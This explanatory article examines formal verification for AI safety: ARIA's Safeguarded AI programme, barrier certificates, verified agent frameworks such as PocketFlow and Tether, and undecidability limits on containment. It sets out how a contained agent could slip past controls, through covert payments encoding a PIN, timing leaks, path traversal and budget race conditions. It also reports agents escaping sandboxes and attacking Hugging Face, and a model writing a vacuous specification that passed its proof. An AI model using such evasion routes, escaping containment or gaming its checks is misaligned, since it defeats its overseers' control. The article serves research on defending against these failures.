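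Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong. Suppose the charge falls in eight of the ten minutes after the sale. Under the model, the chance of this is at most about one in 300, so a cautious monitor would switch to the backup policy, but by then only four units would be left. A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but raise more false alarms. Another precaution is to approve an agent only for a limited time, after which it must obtain a new certificate or hand over to the backup.

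### A barrier certificate for the battery

The certificate in this example could be a *barrier certificate*, the kind of function that gave the bound for the draughty room. Let B = 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of units in the battery. B is never negative, and it equals 1 when the battery is empty, which is the only unsafe state. Losing a unit doubles B and gaining one halves it. If the charge rises with probability two thirds, the average value of B after a minute is

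⅓ × 2B + ⅔ × ½B = B.

So B doesn't rise on average, and it falls on average if the charge is more likely to rise than that. The certificate therefore covers every probability the model allows, even if the wind changes from minute to minute.

We first ignore the fact that the battery can be full. It contains ten units after the sale of eight, so B starts at 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If we ran the island many times and stopped each run at a blackout, the average of B over all the runs would stay at or below 0.001, because B doesn't rise on average. B is 1 in every run that ends in a blackout and is never negative, so at most one run in 1,000 can have a blackout, however long the runs last.

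A full battery breaks this argument, because its charge can fall but not rise. B then rises on average by a third of 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.0000006 per minute. To keep the numbers simple, we can round this up to c = 10⁻⁶. The average of B after N minutes is then at most 0.001 + cN, and so is the chance of a blackout by that time:

- after a day, or 1,440 minutes, it is at most 0.24%
- after 30 days, it is at most 4.4%
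- after a year, it is at most 53%
- after 999,000 minutes, or just under two years, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

If the charge rises with probability exactly two thirds, the true chance of a blackout by then is about 27%, so the bound is pessimistic. But no better certificate could provide useful protection forever, because a long enough run of bad luck will eventually empty a battery of limited size.

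The certificate also covers only one sale. Suppose the agent sells every unit above ten as soon as it arrives. Each sale leaves ten units, so each could have its own certificate for 0.24%, provided that no further sales follow. Because further sales do follow, the battery never contains more than ten units, and the risk of a blackout within a day is about 21%. To catch this, the gatekeeper has to verify the agent's whole policy instead of each sale by itself. When the model includes sales down to ten units, B rises by up to 0.0003 per minute, and the bound for a day is 47%, far above the 1% limit.

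Finding B was easy here because the island has only one quantity to track. A national grid has thousands, too many for anyone to guess a suitable formula. Researchers can instead train a neural network to act as B and then check that it meets the conditions in every state. They also want certificates for more complicated requirements than avoiding an unsafe state. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on certificates for requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and when.

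The proof can't correct a mistake in the model. If the wind is weaker than expected and the charge rises with probability 0.6, the risk of a blackout in the first day is nearly 6%, although the certificate is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the risk of such errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 per minute, the model has up to a 1.4% chance of failing within a day, which is several times the risk in the certificate and enough to break the 1% limit. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which may not stay constant if the agent keeps finding new things to do.

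### ARIA's change of plan

The first thesis divided the programme into three strands. One would build languages and tools for writing models, specifications and certificates. Another would adapt the most advanced AI models to help write all three, and would train agents that are easy to verify. The third would apply the results to tasks such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. These tasks had to be predictable in principle and rest on settled science, which excludes much of what a general-purpose agent might do.

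Dalrymple also wanted an international agreement to use the most powerful AI only in systems with quantitative safety guarantees. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, countries and companies would agree only if the restrictions were short enough and cost them little enough. The thesis put current expectations at 30 years of research, during which safeguarded AI would earn only 3% as much as unrestricted AI. On those terms, no one would want to cooperate. A successful programme might change these expectations to 13 years and 6%, and everyone would then benefit from cooperating as long as the others did too.

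In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand just before applications for its main funding closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the skills the strand was meant to develop, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would turn down every applicant.

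Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that ARIA has moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools strand. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and ARIA has cancelled a planned second funding round for physical systems such as grids and supply chains. The whole programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027.

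Ammann also writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The thesis doesn't explain why, but ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, suggests a reason in its account of the turn to cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped to show that deploying AI with quantitative guarantees was much less risky than offering it through a general-purpose chat service. But rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." A gatekeeper restrains only the agents that people put behind it. If anyone can get a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, an agreement has to bind far more people, and society needs defences against unrestrained agents.

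Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send messages over the internet that used to travel along dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect these connections. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its verified software, which included the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board.

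Cybersecurity is also a good choice because it needs less of a world model. A proof about a firewall can cover every possible message, so nobody has to predict which ones an attacker will send. But this guarantee differs in kind from the one in the first thesis, where the gatekeeper was meant to check what a particular agent would do to the world. A verified firewall contains every agent on the other side of it, including agents no one has studied, but it can't stop them from doing harm by some other route.

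### What cheap proofs change

Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with system size. For a long time, this was a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify an advanced AI system, or even most of the software around it. AI has greatly weakened this objection, as Kan's fully automated proofs about Iris showed. ARIA now plans for many AI agents to work in parallel on proofs that may be orders of magnitude larger than any so far. The agents' shared database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof.

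Proofs that take little work to produce are especially useful for agents that keep changing. Nobody will write a new proof after every update if each one takes experts years, but an AI system can try to. Proof checkers can also help train AI models. A model trained to write code that passes tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem. ARIA expects a proof checker to be much harder to exploit, because a proof has to cover every case.

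However, an AI system that can't fool the checker may still exploit a careless specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Programmers know to look for this mistake in sorting, but a similar gap in the rules for running a power grid could be much harder to notice.

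As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding some tools meant to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also look for situations that meet one candidate specification but violate another. On the island, if a cable breaks, "the battery is never empty" can hold while "the hospital always has power" fails. Seeing this case would help people realise that they meant the second. They would still have to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, which can't be settled by proof.

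The assumptions are at least as difficult. In the first thesis, AI models draft much of the world model, and people review every change. An untrustworthy AI system can't get a false proof past the checker, but it could leave a danger out of the world model, and every later proof would ignore that danger. Ammann therefore lists as an open question how far the programme depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable. AI systems may also produce models and specifications too quickly for people to review them properly. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Someone also has to confirm that each proof is about the system in use and not an earlier version or a different system.

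With an open-ended agent, assumptions have to be checked continually. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that current methods for verifying agents while they learn either need an accurate model or full knowledge of how the environment works, or can't handle large problems. In open-ended settings, the agent has no such model or knowledge. Delgrange proposes that the agent keep measuring how well its model matches the world, and that the verifier certify only behaviour for which the match is good enough.

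For example, a delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse may discover a shortcut. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and hasn't yet built or tested the whole system. The system would let an agent invent new behaviour wherever its model is reliable. Elsewhere, the agent would first have to collect data, which may itself be dangerous on a route that forklifts use.

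## The case for proofs about the agent's interface alone

Some researchers want to build the software around an AI agent on the same principle as a verified firewall. A language model by itself only produces text. Other software, called an *agentic framework*, turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or making a payment. If all the agent's effects pass through this framework, people can prove properties of the framework without having to explain how the agent works.

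The idea of verifying only the interface is older than today's agents. *Verification / Security / Containment* (Kumar, 2019) sketched a formally verified box with restricted input and output, but called containment "not a complete solution to control". *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) carries out such a proof for an existing framework. It compares the approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

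### Typed actions and boundary events

A *typed action* is a request in a fixed format. For example, an agent might have only two kinds of action, read(file) and pay(amount), where the amount is a whole number of euros from 1 to 100. The model can write anything, but text that doesn't fit the format never becomes an action. A *boundary event* is what the framework does in the outside world in response to a request. If the agent requests pay(60), the framework may pay 60 euros or refuse, and a refusal counts as an event with no effect.

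Suppose the agent's owner also wants to cap total spending at 1,000 euros. The framework can be a state machine that stores the total spent so far, t, which starts at 0. When the agent requests pay(x), the framework checks whether t + x is at most 1,000. If so, it pays and adds x to t. Otherwise, it refuses and leaves t unchanged. No step can take t above 1,000, so no sequence of steps can either, however long. Unlike the certificate for the island's battery, this guarantee doesn't weaken with time.

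Moon and Varshney describe each step by the state s, the action a that the framework receives, the event e that it produces and the new state s′. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. Here it requires each payment to be between 1 and 100 euros and to leave the total at 1,000 or less. A property is *boundary-enforceable* if it can be stated in terms of actions, their arguments, events and the state. Spending caps and bans on opening certain files qualify, but honesty doesn't, because judging it requires interpreting what the agent writes.

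### The theorem

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple model M and a more detailed one, I, that is closer to the working program. Suppose M records the total spent, t, while I records the balance remaining, b. Their states correspond when t + b = 1,000. I *refines* M if three conditions hold:

- The starting states correspond. Here, M starts with nothing spent and I with 1,000 euros left.
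- Whenever I takes a step from a state that corresponds to M's, M can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the new states also correspond. A payment of 60 euros lowers b by 60 and raises t by 60.
- If M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step satisfies I's policy.

The theorem states that if M satisfies its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then

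Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every step i ≥ 0 and every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …

The proof starts with any run of I. By the first two conditions, M can match each step in turn, which gives a complete run of M with the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies M's policy, so by the third condition every step of the original run satisfies I's policy.

The argument holds regardless of what chooses the actions. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, where they represent the AI model as an empty procedure that may return any action. Whether the real model is a helpful assistant, a random number generator or a hostile superintelligence that has memorised the framework's code, it can only produce a sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence. This makes the approach attractive for open-ended agents, because any new plan they invent is still a series of reads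 and payments.

However, the theorem is about I, so it holds for the deployed system only if every outside effect available to the agent corresponds to an event in I. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*. The AI agents that left some of their test environments in 2026 show why paths missing from the model matter.

Each event must also have the effect that the proof assumes. Suppose a programmer allows negative amounts, and an agent that has already spent 1,000 euros requests pay(−900). The framework lowers its recorded total to 100. If the bank ignores the request, the agent can then spend another 900 euros. The proof that the recorded total never exceeds 1,000 is still valid, but 1,900 euros have left the account.

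### What the spending cap leaves open

The cap on the total needs its own rule, because a limit of 100 euros per payment still lets an agent spend 100,000 euros in 1,000 payments. The budget field in *AIP* (2026), a protocol by which agents delegate authority to each other, only sets a ceiling for each authorisation, so other software has to track total spending.

Even a rule about the total can fail if several agents share the budget. Suppose they have spent 900 euros and two of them request 100 euros each at the same moment. If the framework checks both requests before recording either payment, it approves both, and the total reaches 1,100. This can't happen in the proof, because its state machine takes one step at a time. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this kind of error with agents that shared a budget for calls to AI models. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they could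 check the budget counter simultaneously, but never when they had to take turns. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, including one that left a user with an unintended bill of about $2,150.

The agent can also do harm without breaking either limit. It could pay a fraudster 90 euros. It could also read a file containing a four-digit PIN and send the PIN to an accomplice as two payments. Each payment can be any of 100 amounts, so two payments can encode any of the 10,000 PINs. To send 4711, the agent could add one to each pair of digits, so that neither payment is ever zero, and pay 48 euros and then 12.

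With only these two actions, the agent can't tell its owner what it found in a file. Suppose the designer adds a third, say(text). The framework can limit a message's length and recipients, but the agent might still persuade its owner to transfer 5,000 euros from another account. The framework would record one permitted message and no payment. Whether the message does harm depends on what it means and who reads it, which no rule about the format of actions covers. Moon and Varshney accept that deception and manipulation are outside their method's scope.

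They nevertheless classify their guarantee as "universal" and rank it above what training can provide. It covers every possible agent, but only for properties the interface can express.

### Verifying PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that runs an agent's workflow as a graph. Each node performs a task and emits an action, which determines the next node. The verified version allows four kinds of action and enforces three rules: the agent may read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

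Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. An AI model that can see a program may write a specification that just describes what the program already does, and any program satisfies a description of its own behavior. To prevent this, the model that writes the safety property gets a description of the interface and a template of trusted properties, but not the code. Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier. Each specification must then pass three checks: Dafny must be able to read it, the proof must fail when its main content is removed, and the proof must fail when an AI model inserts a plausible mistake into it.

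To find out what the barrier contributes, they ran the system on two workflows, once with the barrier and once without it. One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents before answering a question. All four runs passed every check, and Dafny accepted every proof. Verifying each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (word fragments), and the runs without the barrier used 25–56% more than those with it.

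Removing the barrier made little difference for the file-reading workflow. The specification gained an extra condition and some comments quoting the code, but it still constrained the program.

The difference was serious for the document workflow, whose template had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. With the barrier, the AI model recorded documents in the list of tool calls, so the proof established that the agent read only approved documents. Without the barrier, the model could see that the workflow made no tool calls, so it left the list empty. An empty list satisfies the rule that every item must be approved, so Dafny accepted the proof even though nothing checked which documents the agent read.

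The three checks missed this because they test a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that every list a safety rule covers can contain at least one item. Four runs are too few to measure how often the failure occurs or how reliably the barrier prevents it, but one case shows that a specification can pass all three checks and still be useless.

A specification can also check too little. PocketFlow's file rule tests whether a path starts with the workspace path. Unless other software resolves the path first, "/work/../passwords" would pass, even though the two dots lead out of the workspace. The tool rule tests only the tool's name, so if web search is approved, the agent could put the contents of a private file into a search query.

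A framework that refuses every request would satisfy all three rules. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore proposes to bound behaviour from both sides:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_min is the set it must be able to produce, and L_max is the set it is allowed to produce. For the paying agent, L_min might include paying a 50-euro bill whenever at least 50 euros remain. The PocketFlow theorem establishes only an upper limit.

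### Agents that run arbitrary commands

The guarantee is strongest when the interface is narrow. Many coding agents, however, can run any shell command, including ones that delete files, start programs or send data over the internet. A proof that such an agent takes only permitted actions guarantees almost nothing if running any shell command is permitted.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a narrow interface. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates what the command did into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and a policy written in Lean determines whether the changes take effect. The policy also tracks where information goes. For example, an agent may upload a status report, but if it copies a confidential inventory into the report, the same upload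 command fails.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of one such policy for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none is there at the start. Such a rule would prevent the agent in the earlier example from reading the PIN at all.

The proofs don't cover the translation from commands to actions. When Sistla and colleagues set an AI agent to attack the system, its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed gaps in the translation. The zero is an estimate from ten tasks, not a proof. The translation also has to be cautious. If an agent searches every file on a disk for a word, the system treats the agent as having read all the secret ones and blocks it.

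Some attacks involve no forbidden flow of information. For example, an agent may insert malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues examined recorded runs from two sets of tests for coding agents and found that 28% in one and 22% in the other required judging content, which no formal monitor can do.

### Underneath the verified layer

Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't cover timing, concurrency, hardware or side channels (unintended ways for information to leak). An agent could leak a secret to anyone who can see when its requests arrive, by pausing for one second to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. The state machine would permit every event because it has no clock.

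They compare these exclusions to those of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its exclusions and warns that even with proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world." The comparison is fair for hardware, but seL4's proofs cover lower-level code.

| Possible source of failure | Verified PocketFlow | seL4 |
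|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Trusts Dafny's verifier and compiler | A tool checks the compiled code on some types of processor |
| Code around the verified part | Trusts the code that turns the model's text into typed actions | Trusts about 1,200 lines of start-up code and some hand-written assembly code |
| Ways around the verified part | Assumes that there are none | Assumes that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel |
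| Timing leaks | Not covered | Not covered |
| Faulty hardware | Not covered | Not covered |

PocketFlow also runs on Python and an ordinary operating system, and a flaw in either could let the agent bypass it. Work on seL4 is also unfinished, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing research on concurrency, timing leaks and better hardware models.

Experience with other verified software suggests that bugs are likely to be in these unproved parts. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, including IronFleet, whose style of proof Moon and Varshney follow. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the thin layer of code that connected the verified parts to networks and disks,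 but none in the verified protocols. One bug let a client inject commands into a server, and two could have made the tools approve incorrect programs.

More recent cases fit the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which an AI agent ran a verified compression program about 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program depends on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a Lean function that returned an empty string according to its logical definition but a whole sentence when compiled. A framework with such a function could have a valid proof and still behave differently from what was proved.

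Moon and Varshney argue that the match between a specification and the running software doesn't weaken as AI models become more capable. That is true, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a mismatch that already exists. To limit the damage, they recommend placing a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on its computer, beneath the verified framework. But sandboxes usually rely on unverified software too. In April 2026, for example, researchers disclosed a nearly ten-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary program extra privileges.

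## The case that no general safety checker can exist

Each proof so far concerns a system that someone designed with a proof in mind, such as a thermostat, a gatekeeper or a verified framework. A general safety checker would be much more useful. It would always determine correctly whether a program was safe, given the code of any program, including an AI agent or the operating system underneath it. Several researchers argue that such a checker is mathematically impossible, building on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

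### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever on that input.

The proof that there is no such algorithm is short. Suppose somebody has one, called H, so that H(p, x) is "stops" if program p stops on input x, and "runs forever" if it doesn't. A program's code is just text, so one program can take another's code, or its own, as input. Now write a program D that takes the code of any program p, computes H(p, p) and does the opposite:

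- If H(p, p) is "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
- If H(p, p) is "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H(D, D) is "stops" and stops if H(D, D) is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H can't exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's code, D does the opposite of what each program does on the diagonal, where that program runs on its own code.

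Once H is a particular piece of code, D either stops or doesn't, and another checker may get it right, but that checker will fail on the version of D built from it. A list of exceptions can't fix this. If a checker that always gives an answer were wrong about only finitely many cases, adding a table of correct answers would make it perfect. Since no checker can be perfect, every checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many cases.

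Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that Turing originally asked whether a machine would ever print a given symbol. Replacing "print a given symbol" with "perform a forbidden action" turns this into a question about safety.

### Behaviour and code

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every property of a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property is behavioural if any two programs that behave identically on every input either both have it or both lack it. "Answers 'yes' when the input is 7" is one example. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a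 property of a program's description, which an algorithm can easily check.

To prove this, suppose that an idle program, which runs forever and does nothing, lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose a program q that has the property. For any machine M and input w, write a program r that first runs M on w without showing output, and then does whatever q does. If M stops, r behaves like q, so it has the property. If M never stops, r behaves like the idle program, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could always tell whether r had the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

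*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) uses the proof assistant Coq to derive the undecidability of the halting problem from Rice's theorem, rather than the other way around. It first proves Rice's theorem from the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has whole-number solutions.

Rice's theorem covers only a program's final output, whereas safety rules also cover what a program does while running, such as deleting a file. The proof works for such actions too. It doesn't work for speed, because a fast program and a slow one can produce the same output.

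Checking a program's code can still establish some facts about its behaviour. A program that contains no instruction for deleting files, and can't call other software that does, will never delete one. A checker that looks for the instruction is sound, but it also rejects programs that contain the instruction and never reach it. Rice's theorem allows such a cautious checker because it only rules out tests that classify every program correctly.

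### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (first released in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021), applies the halting problem to AI systems far more intelligent than people. The paper starts from a best case, in which people have written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies as a program. The AI system is a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the result.

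The argument uses three short algorithms:

1. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people, and "false" otherwise.
2. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D). It blocks R if the answer is "true" and lets R run if the answer is "false".
3. HaltHarm(T, I) takes a Turing machine T, which is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and an input I. Its first line runs T on I. Its second line runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time to do it.

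The first line of HaltHarm harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. The second line harms people, but it runs only once T stops. HaltHarm(T, I) is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I, so a correct Harm algorithm could be used to determine whether any machine stops on any input. No algorithm can do that, so Harm can't exist. Neither can Control, because we could determine the same thing by checking which programs it blocked.

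This proves that no algorithm can judge every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any Turing machine, that D can contain any input to such a machine, and that R's language includes HarmHumans(). They conclude that containment is impossible in principle. But an ordinary laptop connected to a dangerous machine meets the same conditions. These conditions concern what R can run and don't establish that it would ever run HaltHarm. If R can simulate every Turing machine but its code never calls HarmHumans() or does anything else harmful, the right answer for R is always "false".

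Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment. A control strategy must stop the AI system whenever there is reason to predict harm, and must allow it to act otherwise. Locking the system in a room with no way to communicate doesn't count, because that blocks harmless actions too. In the abstract of the journal version, they limit the claim to "total containment".

They also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, because some programs display superintelligence and others don't. But they state the theorem for all properties, though it covers only properties of a program's behaviour. To apply it, someone would first have to define superintelligence exactly in terms of behaviour, and even then the theorem would rule out only a test that worked for every program. People could still recognise a particular superintelligent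 machine by what it did. Whether a program passes a fixed exam within an hour, for example, is decidable, since one can run the program for an hour.

Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to illustrate how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. These are the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The five-state champion, from 1989, writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it held the record, because about 40 other five-state machines had not been shown to run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) has since settled the question. One six-state machine known by 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

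Size is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to inspect, although Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligent machine must be harder to inspect because it is much larger. The seL4 kernel has thousands of lines of code and a proof of correctness, because its programmers wrote it with a proof in mind, whereas nobody designed those 40 machines to be easy to understand.

The paper acknowledges that in practice people feel safe running billions of programs without proof that none of them will set off a nuclear war. It questions whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence that learns and adapts. It also dismisses formal verification, on the grounds that it works only for restricted programs and that such programs couldn't help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The theorem doesn't support this last claim, which is a prediction about which programs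 will be useful.

### What evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle uses the same construction to ask a more precise question about a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for programs that may run and one for programs that may not. If every entry needs a certificate that a machine can check, can either rulebook be complete?

Running a program long enough will reveal any violation of the rule "never perform the forbidden action", so a procedure can eventually list every program that breaks the rule. No procedure can list exactly the programs that obey it, because there is no general method for confirming that a program will never perform the action.

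For two other common rules, neither rulebook can be complete. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same things whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and responsiveness requires it to answer every request eventually. The table describes the programs that Pérez-Acle uses in the proofs, where M is any machine. For each program in the table, a complete rulebook would confirm every case in which M never stops, which no procedure can do.

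| Rule | Program that complies exactly when M never stops | Program that breaks the rule exactly when M never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Run M, then perform the action | None, because running a program exposes any violation |
| Publish the same things whatever the secret is | Run M, then publish the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M, then publish 0 |
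| Answer every request, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on | For request n, run M for n steps. Answer if M is still running, otherwise loop forever | Run M, then answer |

The second program for confidentiality reveals the secret if M never stops, because it publishes 0 for one secret and nothing for the other. If M does stop, the program publishes 0 for both secrets and complies, because the observer in this model ignores timing, so a delay doesn't count as a leak. Someone watching a run for each secret, who has seen only the first publish, can't tell whether the second is slow or will never publish.

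Pérez-Acle also characterises which rules about visible behaviour allow evidence to confirm compliance. For such a rule, an algorithm must be able to list finite records of events that each permanently establish compliance. "Has published a signed statement before acting" meets this condition because nothing the program does later can undo it, but "has never opened the safe" does not, because the program may open the safe at the next step. The idle program from the proof of Rice's theorem provides a quick check, because evidence can never fully confirm that programs fall on the same side of a rule as the idle program.

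Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules that programs satisfy by visibly doing something. This makes compliance easier to certify, but a program can still publish its signed statement and then open the safe.

Any sound rulebook of permitted programs leaves out infinitely many safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct an example. Program q searches for a certificate of its own safety that the rulebook would accept. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden action. A sound rulebook can't accept any such certificate, because q would then find it and perform the action. So q searches forever without performing the action, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook leaves out.

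The program q consists of the rulebook's own checking code plus a fixed amount of extra code, about 940 characters in Pérez-Acle's tests. A sound rulebook of n bits therefore omits a safe program of about n bits. Adding q to the rulebook makes a new rulebook, which omits another safe program. Anyone who knows that the original rulebook is sound can still follow this argument and conclude that q is safe.

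### Programs that depend on unsolved problems

Pérez-Acle also gives a much simpler example, a program that doesn't refer to its own rulebook. It checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it reaches one that isn't the sum of two primes. In 1742, Christian Goldbach conjectured that there is no such number. People have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any ordinary test, but certifying it would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. A Turing machine can carry out this search with just 25 states.

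Goldbach's conjecture remains open. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). It states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes qualify, but so do numbers such as 8 and 12, which means a program looking for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture could still find one.

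Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, provided a similar example. Researchers had built a 744-state machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an AI model to prove a more general statement in Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean endorsed the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, the next day. A gatekeeper can now certify a program that runs the 744-state machine and opens the safe if the machine stops, although the program was already safe before anyone could prove it.

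The usual axioms of mathematics aren't enough to prove that some safe programs are safe. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, describe a machine with 7,910 states that presumably runs forever. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, nobody can prove from those axioms that the machine never stops. A program that runs this machine and then opens a safe would presumably never reach the second step, so it is presumably harmless, but ZFC can't prove this. Stronger axioms might provide a proof, but people would have to trust those axioms. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that every consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic leaves some true statements about safety unproved.

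More capable AI models can't remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider any system in which an AI model suggests candidates, such as possible attacks on a program, and a checker tests them. If the system gives up after a set number of attempts, it will report "no attack" for infinitely many programs that have one. If it never gives up, it will run forever on every safe program. A more capable model finds more of the attacks within a given number of attempts, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

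Kang and Kim's example is the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by combining several unknown flaws. One working attack was enough to show that the sandbox was unsafe, a possibility that no number of failed attacks could have ruled out. Undecidability doesn't explain the escape, because the theorem doesn't show that this sandbox, or a better one, was impossible to verify.

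### Complexity as a barrier

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to explain the problem by the complexity of what AI systems do. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since there are far fewer short programs than possible records.

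Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that a sound formal theory can't prove K(x) > n for any particular string x once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search the theory's proofs for one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and then print that x. The program needs to contain only the theory's rules, the search procedure and the number n. If the rules and the search take 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes about 20 bits to write, the whole program is roughly 10,020 bits long. It would print a string that the theory has proved no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

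Hasan adds a safety condition to this theorem. Let x encode an AI system's input, its output and a policy, and let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. By Chaitin's argument, no sound theory can prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity.

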